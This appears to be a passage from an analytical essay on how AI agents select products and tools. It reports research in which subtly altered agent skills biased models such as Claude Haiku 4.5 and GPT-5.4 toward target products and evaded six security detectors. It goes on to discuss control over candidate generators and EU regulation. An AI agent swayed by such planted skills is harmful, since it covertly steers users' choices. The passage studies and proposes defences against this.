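These figures come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 50 requests three times each for both tasks. The same altered skills worked on five other models. With GPT-5.4, the target's share rose from 31% to 56% for sports products and from 7% to 75% for Python packages.

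None of the six security detectors in the study distinguished the altered skills from the originals, though four caught a cruder version that told the agent what to choose. ClawHub and two other registries listed the altered skills without any warning about the attack.

The evidence that this harmed users is weaker. The target package was a legitimate choice, and an AI judge rated the resulting code only slightly lower, at 0.51 out of 1 compared with 0.56. The researchers didn't run the code or test whether the difference was statistically significant.

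Santander's design would probably offer limited protection against a biased skill, because the skill would affect the scores the agent passes to the reducer. The diversity rules might keep some alternatives in the final set, but they couldn't correct the comparison. Li and colleagues suggest testing the agent's behaviour instead, by comparing its choices with and without the skill or swapping two products' names or features. A log of the exact candidate set would make such tests easier, because an investigator could give the agent the same options again.

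### Who checks the outside generator?

Moving candidate generation out of the agent gives control over the options to whoever writes the generator's rules. A bank could leave out a competitor's cheaper loan, and a marketplace could favour tools that pay it a commission. Like Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, the owner of the generator can influence the result without making the final choice. Fixed rules are easier to inspect than a model's reasoning, but only for someone who has access to them.

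Letting the rules learn from experience can concentrate this power further. In *Selection as Power*'s simulations, a system that learned without limits came to choose one option almost every time. Limiting how far it could favour any option prevented this. The simulations assumed a perfect judge of each result, which real systems rarely have, and kept the candidate generator fixed.

An outside regulator could check the operator, but current law seems to cover web search more clearly than tool search. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function is now subject to rules on risk assessment, risk reduction, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. Rijo (2026),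 in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026 and adds that the rules also require advertising transparency.

Auditors could use these powers to examine how ChatGPT selects web pages, though they would need records of the pages it nearly selected to find many of the exclusions. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A registry that searches only its own tools doesn't seem to fit that definition, although other parts of the Act might apply to it.

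Self-preferencing, in which a company ranks its own products above its rivals', is a separate issue. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts it for platforms that the Commission has designated, so whether the restriction covers an agent depends partly on which service the agent belongs to. Competition authorities have begun to examine the sector, and France's Autorité de la concurrence published its views on competition among AI agents in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. Self-preferencing could be hard to prove when an agent recommends a single product, because the user never sees the list from which a rival was missing.
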